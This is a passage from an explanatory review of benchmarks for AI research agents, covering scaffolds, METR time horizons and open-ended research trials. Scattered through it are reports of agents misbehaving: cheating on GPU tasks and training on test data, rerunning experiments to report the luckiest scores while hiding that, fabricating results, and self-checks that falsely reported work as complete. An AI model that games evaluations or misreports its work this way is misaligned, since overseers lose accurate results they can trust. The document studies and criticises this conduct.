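Agents also find shortcuts that nobody left for them deliberately. On PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues caught agents training on the test questions and downloading models that others had already trained. In Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues' *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an agent cheated in 55% of its attempts to write faster GPU code. After an automated process rewrote its scaffold, the rate was 32%, compared with 39% for a scaffold that people had developed over two years. The process selected scaffolds for their scores on hidden data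 from other tasks, so the fall in cheating was a side effect. Even the lowest of these rates is too high to take the visible scores at face value, because two agents with the same score aren't equally competent if only one of them earned it honestly.

Better security helps against cheating. Starace and colleagues searched the records of 646 PaperBench runs for banned websites, such as those holding the original code, and gave a zero to the ten runs that had used them. But such a search detects only the kinds of cheating that people thought to look for.

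### Old competitions and public solutions

Kaggle winners often publish their code and explain how they won. A model may have been trained on those explanations, so MLE-bench has the same contamination problem as an exam with published answers.

Chan and Chowdhury's team ran three tests of whether models scored well by recalling the competitions from training. They measured GPT-4o's familiarity with each competition's pages by the probability it assigned to their exact words, and found no correlation with its results. They rewrote all 75 descriptions to hide which competition each came from, and the medal rate fell only from 8.5% to 8.4%. A plagiarism detector also found no medal-winning program that closely matched the popular public ones.

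This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o wasn't copying, but weak evidence about models released two years later, which could have been trained on more Kaggle material and are much better at using their training. The detector also can't catch an agent that reproduces a winning strategy from its training data but writes its own code for it. The early agents won medals mainly in competitions that ended by 2022, but the later competitions were often harder, so we can't tell from the dates alone whether memorization helped.

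Using a known strategy isn't always cheating, because engineers are supposed to know what has worked before and routinely look up similar problems. But a score from a famous old competition can't show how an agent would do on a problem with no published solution.

Developers can also prepare models for the format. *MLExpert* (2026) trained models on records of agents solving Kaggle-style tasks, after removing any that overlapped with MLE-bench. This is legitimate, like a student practising on past papers, but it may improve competition scores more than it improves other machine-learning work.

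If developers repeatedly see hidden test scores while building an agent and use them to guide changes, the test becomes another validation set. In the development study in *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026), test grades were visible between rounds and influenced later changes to the system. The paper warns that its medal count is not a single-attempt success rate.

### One model, many scores

An automatically scored machine-learning task measures the combined performance of a model, a scaffold and a budget, whereas an exam score depends mostly on the model. It can be hard to tell which of the three is responsible for a task result.

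In the first MLE-bench tests, GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with the AIDE scaffold, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. OpenHands and MLAB, which are general-purpose scaffolds, tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its answer. The model's knowledge of machine learning was the same in all three cases, so no exam could have predicted the elevenfold difference between AIDE and MLAB.

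Scaffolds still affect scores with newer models, though usually by less. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on a benchmark of 20 machine-learning tasks, where a score of 1 represents the best published result. At each step, the agent wrote several possible programs and tried small experiments on them before choosing one to run in full. This raised its average score from 0.684 to 0.729 with no change of model.

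More elaborate scaffolds aren't necessarily better. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on 18 research tasks, all with GPT-5.4 and the same code editor. A complicated agent that explores many branches of possible changes had the best average improvement, 0.193. A very simple one, which makes a change and keeps it only if the validation score rises, got 0.192. Neither token use nor running time was significantly related to an agent's results.

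More time improves results in some settings. GPT-4o's medal rate on MLE-bench rose from 8.7% to 11.8% when it had 100 hours instead of 24. In *ScienceFlow* (2026), an agent had medals in 35 of the 75 competitions after four hours and in 54 by the end. The figure of 54 counts the best of three runs, so it also reflects the benefit of extra attempts. It may be useful to a company that can run three attempts and reliably pick the best, but the average of single runs is more relevant to someone who plans to let an agent work once, unsupervised.

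Differences in scaffold and budget complicate correlating exam scores with task scores. If one developer submits its model with an excellent scaffold and another with a poor one, the correlation can be low even if the exam measures the models' abilities perfectly. A fair test would give every model the same scaffold and budget, although a shared scaffold may still suit some models better than others. Starace and colleagues found that, on PaperBench, a scaffold that stopped models from finishing early nearly doubled o1's score but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 21.0% to 16.1%.

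### Code that passes and code that people accept

MLE-bench grades only a file of predictions. A program that no colleague could understand or reuse gets the same medal as a clean one that makes the same predictions, so the score omits part of what employers pay engineers for.

METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) measured this omission in software engineering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. None of the passing code was ready for the maintainers to accept, because of problems such as missing tests, poor formatting and low general quality. METR estimated that fixing these problems would take 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task. The agent's work might still save time, but far less than it would if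 passing code were ready to accept.

Eighteen tasks and one model from early 2025 are a small sample. In a larger follow-up in 2026, METR had maintainers review agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems, and the maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, so the share rejected may well be lower now.

Some newer benchmarks try to score quality directly. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* includes Senior SWE-bench, which counts a solution only if it is correct and "tasteful". The best models, including Claude Opus 5, succeed 34.7% of the time, although Opus 5 scores 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The quality requirement doesn't account for all of that gap, because the tasks are also meant for senior engineers and Snorkel deliberately builds its benchmarks around things agents still fail at.

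None of these studies covers machine-learning code. The problem could be smaller there, because researchers run much of their code once and never maintain it. It could also be worse, because a careless experiment can produce a believable but wrong number without failing any test. PaperBench partly addresses this by having an AI model inspect the code as well as the results. The model agreed with human markers on about 83% of criteria, so it could still make many mistakes on any single paper.

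### Exams and scored tasks compared

| | Exam benchmark | Scored task benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low | Often thousands of dollars or GPU-hours |
| Realism | Tests knowledge and short reasoning | Tests working code and experiments, with the goal supplied |
| Reliability | Many short questions, but often saturated | Few tasks, and results vary between runs |
| Cheating | Memorised answers | Memorised solutions, leaks and exploits |

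These tasks cost far more to run than exams. One pass through MLE-bench takes 1,800 GPU-hours, and the recommended three passes take 5,400. Running o1 on all 20 PaperBench papers cost about $8,000, plus about $1,300 for the AI marker. Generating the 970-question machine-learning exam described earlier cost $284, and anyone can then give it to a new model very cheaply.

Scored tasks are expensive, so benchmarks have few of them, which makes their results less reliable. If the 75 competitions in MLE-bench were a random sample of machine-learning problems, a medal rate of 70% would have a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 75), or about 5.3 points. The leaderboard's error margins are often close to one point, but they reflect only the variation between repeated runs on the same competitions. On RE-Bench, each problem counts for 14% of the total. PaperBench has 8,316 criteria, but its effective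 sample is much smaller because one early bug can make hundreds of them fail together.

Unreliable task scores can make a good exam look like a bad predictor. Let *R* be a test's reliability, meaning the correlation between two independent repetitions of it. If the true correlation between exam and task ability is *r*, the correlation that a researcher can expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\,\sqrt{R_{\text{exam}}\,R_{\text{task}}}.$$

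If the true correlation were 0.80 and the reliabilities were 0.9 for the exam and 0.5 for the tasks, a researcher would observe a correlation of only about 0.54. These numbers are invented, but unreliable measurement does lower observed correlations, which is one reason to be careful when interpreting low correlations between exam scores and agents' results.

Scored tasks give a model more ways to cheat than exams do, but they also leave more evidence of how it got its result. An investigator can read an agent's code and logs, rerun the program and check whether it really trained a model, whereas a memorised answer to a multiple-choice question looks the same as one the model worked out. This evidence helps only if somebody checks it, which adds to the cost.

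The strongest argument for scored tasks is their realism. An agent that trains a working model has shown that it can do so under the task's conditions, which an exam answer can't show. But a more realistic test doesn't necessarily predict performance on other work better. In revised estimates for people, work samples predict job performance slightly less well than job-knowledge tests. A medal in a competition to distinguish ships from icebergs is direct evidence that an agent can build a classifier from clean data, but only indirect evidence that it could work out why a model has become worse since last week.

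## Why does success fall as tasks get longer?

An exam score is an average over separate questions, so one wrong answer costs one mark. Long tasks are less forgiving. Suppose that tracing the six-point drop takes 100 steps, such as reading a log, comparing two files or starting a training run, and that a mistake at any step ruins the investigation. If an agent gets each step right with probability *q*, whatever happened before, it succeeds with probability *q*¹⁰⁰:

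$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37, \qquad 0.999^{100} \approx 0.90.$$

Suppose a task has 100 steps, each of which must succeed, and errors are independent. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step will complete the task about 37% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable will complete it about 90% of the time.

An exam would barely separate these two agents, even if its questions tested exactly the right steps. On 100 questions, the first would average 99% and the second 99.9%, and they would tie with full marks about a third of the time. On the 970-question textbook exam, where roughly 3% of the answers in the key seem to be wrong, they would score about 96% and 97%. Few people would guess from those scores that the second agent finishes the 100-step job more than twice as often as the first.

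Adding questions to an exam makes it more precise but doesn't make it a long task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could share the work. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

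### Measuring a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. One of the shortest tasks, picking out a certain type of file from four file names, takes people three seconds, while a much longer one, speeding up a program that tests financial trades, takes eight hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task is two hours long.

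METR then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve of success against length:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50% for any *β*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. On METR's tasks, doubling the length has typically multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8.

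The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon means roughly even odds of success on average across two-hour tasks, not on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

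### From two seconds to a working week

In the 2025 results, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It doubled every 207 days over those six years, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, and possibly faster from 2024. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter. GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

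METR revised its task suite in January 2026 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Even so, METR (2026) reported that the latest models failed relatively few tasks in the new suite, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated within weeks.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

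METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing coverage in The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour working week would be at the top of Cotra's range.

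| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
| o3 (2025) | about 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 (2025) | about 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (late 2026) | about a working week |

These figures come from different versions of the task suite, so they are more reliable for the overall growth than for any single step.

The November update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One difficulty is that METR can hardly pay many people to spend weeks on each task, so it has to estimate how long the longest ones take. Another is that a program can't score judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded the designs. The researchers found none useful, yet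 they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the bar must be lower than usefulness. Grades this coarse show METR that models have improved, but METR can't fit a doubling time to them. Matt Putz, a co-author of the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### A constant rate of failure

The arithmetic of the 100-step task leads to a simple theory of the whole curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of human work. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

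$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

To find the longest task that the agent completes with probability *p*, rearrange the formula:

$$t = h \log_2(1/p).$$

With a 10-hour horizon, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes about 3.2 hours (10 × 0.322). An employer who needs 99% reliability can trust it only with tasks that take less than about nine minutes (10 × 0.0145 hours).

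The theory also explains why small gains in reliability matter so much. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has a half-life of 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% reliable has a half-life of 693. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times longer. Ord calculated that if horizons kept doubling every seven months, the rate in 2025, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same calculation gives a lag of a little under two years.

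Ord fitted this curve to METR's data for six agents and judged that it matched the data about as well as METR's own curve, better for some agents and worse for others, with one adjustable number instead of two. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. The prediction for GPT-5 is further off, at 44 minutes when METR measured 25.

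Later analyses went against the theory. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, describes how Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve earlier in 2026,

$$p(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}},$$

in which *κ* = 1 means a constant failure rate and a lower *κ* means a rate that appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then accepted that agents probably become less likely to fail as a task proceeds.

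This sounds like good news for agents, but for a given 50% horizon it makes their short-task performance worse:

| Chance of success | Longest task if *κ* = 1 | Longest task if *κ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

Nobody has measured the 99% horizon in the bottom row. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

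Zhao argues that a curve like Hamilton's can't show whether the failure rate really falls during a task. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy one-hour tasks and 10% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, so it averages 50%. If its failure rate on each kind is constant, it will succeed on 81% of easy two-hour tasks and 1% of hard ones, for an average of 41%. This is higher than the 25% that a single constant failure rate would give, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Someone who saw only the averages would think the agent had become more reliable in the second hour.

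Repeated attempts can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as once on a comparable two-hour task. If two short successes are more likely than one long success, the failure rate must rise as the agent works. Zhao's estimates for five leading models in METR's original data suggest such a rise, contrary to Ord's revised view. However, the estimates rest on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and in the 2026 data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Settling the question would require testing agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

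### Noticing and repairing mistakes

In the 100-step calculation, every mistake was fatal, but agents can catch some of their mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong and repairs 90% of those errors before they do any damage. Only 0.1% of steps then cause a failure, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If the agent repairs only half of its errors, the chance is about 61%. An agent can therefore improve greatly at long tasks without making fewer mistakes, and an exam that accepts one answer per question would not detect the improvement.

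METR found signs of this when it read samples of failed attempts. GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while o1 had done so in 2 of 32. o1 more often gave up too early, in 16 failures compared with 8 for GPT-4. The tasks o1 failed were also harder, so the two samples aren't directly comparable.

People may be better than the agents of 2025 were at correcting their earlier mistakes. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, their success rate would have fallen to 6% at 12 hours, but it was more than 20%. Ord suggests this explanation, but also warns that the same pattern would appear if some of the people were more able than others.

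An agent can fix a mistake only if it notices it. The missing system message in Hugging Face's project left test scores unchanged, so an agent checking those scores would have carried on. METR found that agents struggled most when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out relevant information. A silent fault in a training run presents both difficulties, which is a reason to expect agents to succeed less often on the six-point drop than on a programming task of the same length.

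### Exams and agentic tasks in other domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons for nine existing benchmarks. Horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more for the science questions in GPQA, mathematics contests, programming contests and METR's own software tasks. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involved using a computer through its screen or a web browser.

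The difference between exams and agentic work doesn't seem to explain this gap, because METR's software tasks are agentic too, and their horizon was about the same as GPQA's. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain some of it. They caused 75% of failures on one computer-use benchmark, according to its developers. That explanation works less well for the web-browsing benchmark, where agents could read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at it.

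The exam horizons were also less meaningful than the software ones. As models approached the top score on GPQA, questions that took people longer stopped being noticeably harder for the models, so there was no clear decline in success from which to estimate a horizon. Many of the human times were also rough estimates. METR's researcher personally timed some of the mathematics.

These figures are all out of date. Software horizons have since grown about 24-fold, from around 100 minutes to a working week. METR found that computer-use horizons were about two years behind software horizons and doubling at a similar rate. If they have kept pace, they should now be between 24 minutes and an hour, but that is an extrapolation. METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

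### Criticisms of the time horizon

Critics object that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. Each is self-contained, states what counts as success, and has a result that a program can score. METR accepts this criticism. It rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task, and found that among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the others, so using tidy tasks probably inflates the estimated horizon more than its growth rate.

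The people METR timed also lacked the background knowledge that employees have. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. At that ratio, a 40-hour horizon corresponds to between two and eight hours of work by someone who knows the project, as an engineer investigating last week's model usually does.

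Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is far larger. At 80% success, Naam's estimates of METR horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. But Naam's METR figures are projections from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measurements. Some workplace tasks are also impossible to complete as requested. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Assuming a constant failure rate, this would shorten its 80% horizon by a factor of about 3.7. Impossible tasks could explain part of the gap, but they would have to be very common to explain a factor of 33.

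The shortage of long tasks is harder to answer. If a model succeeds on half of 31 tasks, its success rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points. If it succeeds on nearly all of them, METR has to guess the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. This is largely why the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update's longer tasks should help, though they make the horizon depend more on estimates of how long the tasks take people. Cotra accepts that the models have improved quickly but doesn't take any single recent value literally.

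Human time may also be a poor measure of a task's difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They propose keeping the horizon, but correcting its scale and publishing it with charts that show where it is unreliable.

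METR's figures for how long tasks take people contain errors. METR ignores failed attempts, and for some tasks it had no successful attempt to time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the estimated doubling time wrong.

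Most of these errors affect every model, because all the models attempt the same tasks. If METR has underestimated how long the tasks take people, for example, every model's horizon is too short. A comparison between two models is therefore more reliable than the estimate of either model's horizon in hours, as long as the suite still has enough tasks that at least one of the two models fails.

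## How do models do when the research question is open?

Leading agents can now finish many tasks that take a person a working week, as long as someone has defined success in advance. They have done far worse when they had to decide what would count as an answer. In five sets of trials from 2026, agents read the literature, wrote code and ran experiments, but none of their work met the standard the researchers had set.

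### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues call their two trials shadow evaluations because the agent works on the research question of a paper it can't see. Both papers were unpublished, so the agent could not have found the answers online or learned them in training. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold.

One question was whether researchers can control a chatbot's personality traits separately by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other resembled the problem of the engineer's six-point drop. The model TabPFN reads some labelled rows of a table and predicts the labels of new rows. Its accuracy falls without warning when the new rows differ from the ones it has read. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not when the data changed harmlessly, for example through a change of units.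 The alarm had to work without the correct labels for the new rows.

The papers' own authors graded the results on the form that conference reviewers use:

| Criterion | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |

On the TabPFN question, the agent tried six signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal could help. Viet Nguyen, the human paper's lead author, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent then proposed an alarm that used only the model's outputs. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on real changes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

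The agents' literature reviews did impress the authors, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines without help. That surprised the study's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered the question beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. The agents' problems came later. They evidently knew enough about the field to start roughly where the experts had started, and this is the kind of knowledge that exams measure best.

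### How the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues studied the logs and found that the models failed in five ways: they judged poorly what was good enough to publish, responded uncreatively to problems, failed to backtrack, had a poor awareness of time and money, and neglected instructions.

Both agents showed poor judgment early on, rejecting their most ambitious ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. In the personality trial, the agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods but settled on one after five hours. Small tests often miss real effects, so each hasty rejection pushed the agents towards a less interesting idea.

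The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The TabPFN agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never started again with a new idea, although it had more than 100 hours left.

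Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. Both papers ran onto a tenth page. NeurIPS, the target conference, has a nine-page limit and would have rejected them without review.

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the problems, the team repeated the TabPFN trial with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. It found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the Claude agent had mostly worked without one. But its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new. Some experts still think the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter scaffold would fix part of the problem, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news report from *Nature*.

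Two papers are too few to establish a failure rate, since an agent that succeeded half the time would fail on both a quarter of the time. The low marks are more informative than a count of failures, but the people who gave them knew that an AI had written the papers, had answered the same questions themselves, and co-authored the evaluation. The team also discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly.

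Graders may be biased towards their own approach. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) asked 6,749 scientists to rate AI-generated ideas based on their own papers, and they favoured ideas that resembled theirs. Those scientists worked in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, but machine-learning researchers may well do the same. Still, this bias can't explain an excessive page count or a general conclusion drawn from six failed attempts.

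The trial's design may also have encouraged weak papers, because the agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing.

### When the model already knows the answer

An agent can fail at research because it lacks the right idea or because it can't carry the idea out. Epoch AI's InnovationEval comes close to separating these two causes. Epoch gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, without internet access, to invent a new post-training method, a way of improving a language model after it has learned to predict text (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

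Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training considerably. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

Both agents also reran nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model from during training). If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up and Sol didn't mention them at all, so a reader would have had to check the logs to learn that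 the gains were partly luck. The agents in the shadow evaluations had reported their negative results honestly, which suggests that honesty depends on the task as well as the model. The task in InnovationEval was to improve a score, and rerunning was an easy way to do that.

By the time Epoch finished, newer models were available, and these had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without identifying it as SDPO. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments gave poor results. Epoch also ran Fable 5 with the text of the paper. None of these runs matched the original result, and Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with ideas and executing them are both bottlenecks.

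The runs only partly support that conclusion. Epoch had asked for a novel method, so an agent that recognised SDPO had a reason to change or avoid it. A model can also remember a paper's idea without remembering the settings that made it work. Fable 5.1's run is better evidence of poor execution, because the agent had the right idea and dropped it too early. The agents in the shadow evaluations similarly abandoned their best hypotheses.

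Giving Fable 5 the paper is the cleanest comparison, since it changed only what the model knew. Fable 5 still fell short of the published result, and not knowing the idea can't explain that remaining shortfall. But Kirgis and colleagues report that they didn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, so some of the shortfall may come from that restriction. As a human baseline, people trained in machine learning scored only about 41% when they tried to replicate papers for PaperBench, so failing to match a published result isn't unique to AI.

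In InnovationEval, detailed knowledge of one successful answer wasn't enough for these agents to reproduce its full benefit, though the results don't show how much of the gap is due to execution. Exams test general knowledge of machine learning, which helps much less than knowing a successful answer in detail.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) found a different gap between knowledge and performance. It gave agents the records of real biology experiments up to a point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. Across 20 such decisions, the best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but hadn't used it.

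LabBench covers biology and comes from a company. It grades agents against what the laboratory decided, so a good alternative could lose marks. But its result suggests that exams might overestimate research ability because their questions give the model a hint by presenting the relevant evidence.

### Hundreds of papers

Larger studies have found similar failures, though their grading is less thorough. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 papers on 13 computer science topics. The agents used a simple scaffold called ResearchArena to choose their own ideas, run the experiments and write up the results, at about $9 per paper.

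The papers looked good to an AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts. It gave those by Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 5.45 out of 10. Human papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, averaged 5.34 if they had been rejected and 5.59 if they had been accepted. Those two averages are so close that the reviewer can hardly tell good papers from bad ones. If its scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen accepted paper would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one only about 60% of the time. The agents in the shadow evaluations used the same reviewer and gave too much weight to its praise.

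Scores fell when reviewers could also inspect the code and logs. Zhang and Wang's team then checked the papers by hand and found these problems:

| Agent | Paper contradicted by its own files | False references | Experiments too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Kimi K2.5 in Kimi Code | 77% | 72% | 82% |

The GPT-5.4 agent was the most honest of the three, but it often avoided unsupported claims by calling its work a pilot study and testing very little. The Claude agent ran more substantial experiments but sometimes invented results when those experiments failed. A single score for research ability would hide that difference. The GPT-5.4 agent's average score fell slightly when the team repeated eight topics on much more powerful hardware.

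Zhang and Wang's team concludes that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. This conclusion is less certain than the fabrication figures, because the reviewers who saw the code were the same three AI agents and the human inspectors concentrated on honesty rather than novelty.

*Into the Unknown* tested newer models on 15 follow-ups to published or forthcoming papers. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed the follow-ups and listed the conditions a successful one would have to meet. About half had no single number to improve. One, for instance, was to find out how much noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. Nine agents each attempted all 15 with no time limit. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the submitted paper didn't match its code or its numbers contradicted the records.

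The zero understates how well the agents did, because a submission had to meet every condition. GPT-6 Astra met about 84% of the criteria for the research itself. Even if there were only 20 criteria, and an agent met each independently with that probability, it would meet all of them about 3% of the time. Many failures also involved record-keeping, with 128 submissions lacking required files or logs. Of the 135 submissions, 83 fell short of the scientists' research targets and 52 did not.

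GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 submissions, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol and four for Claude Opus 5.5. The other six agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have graded its own work leniently, but that can't explain the improvement from Claude Opus 5, which never passed, to Opus 5.5.

In a manual check of the logs of 64 submissions, the benchmark's creators found 58 in which the agent had accepted its own work too readily. Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a checking program that used the same incomplete list and reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete. The omission would not have caused an error message, so only someone who compared the result with the original plan could have found it.

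Only a few of the 15 problems involve machine learning, and those apply it to scientific data. Results in other fields also vary. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports on a study in which 900 agents in 35 laboratories produced rigorous research, but their work was less novel than humans' and they still needed guidance.

### The newest models

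FrontierML, which the startup Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, is the most recent test of open-ended machine-learning research. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, each agent gets 12 hours on one of 25 problems, such as training a language model without backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a model's weights. The agent has powerful GPUs and a library of papers and datasets, but it can't see how its result will be scored, so it has to devise its own measure of progress and decide how far to trust it. This makes FrontierML a useful intermediate test between a Kaggle competition and a shadow evaluation.

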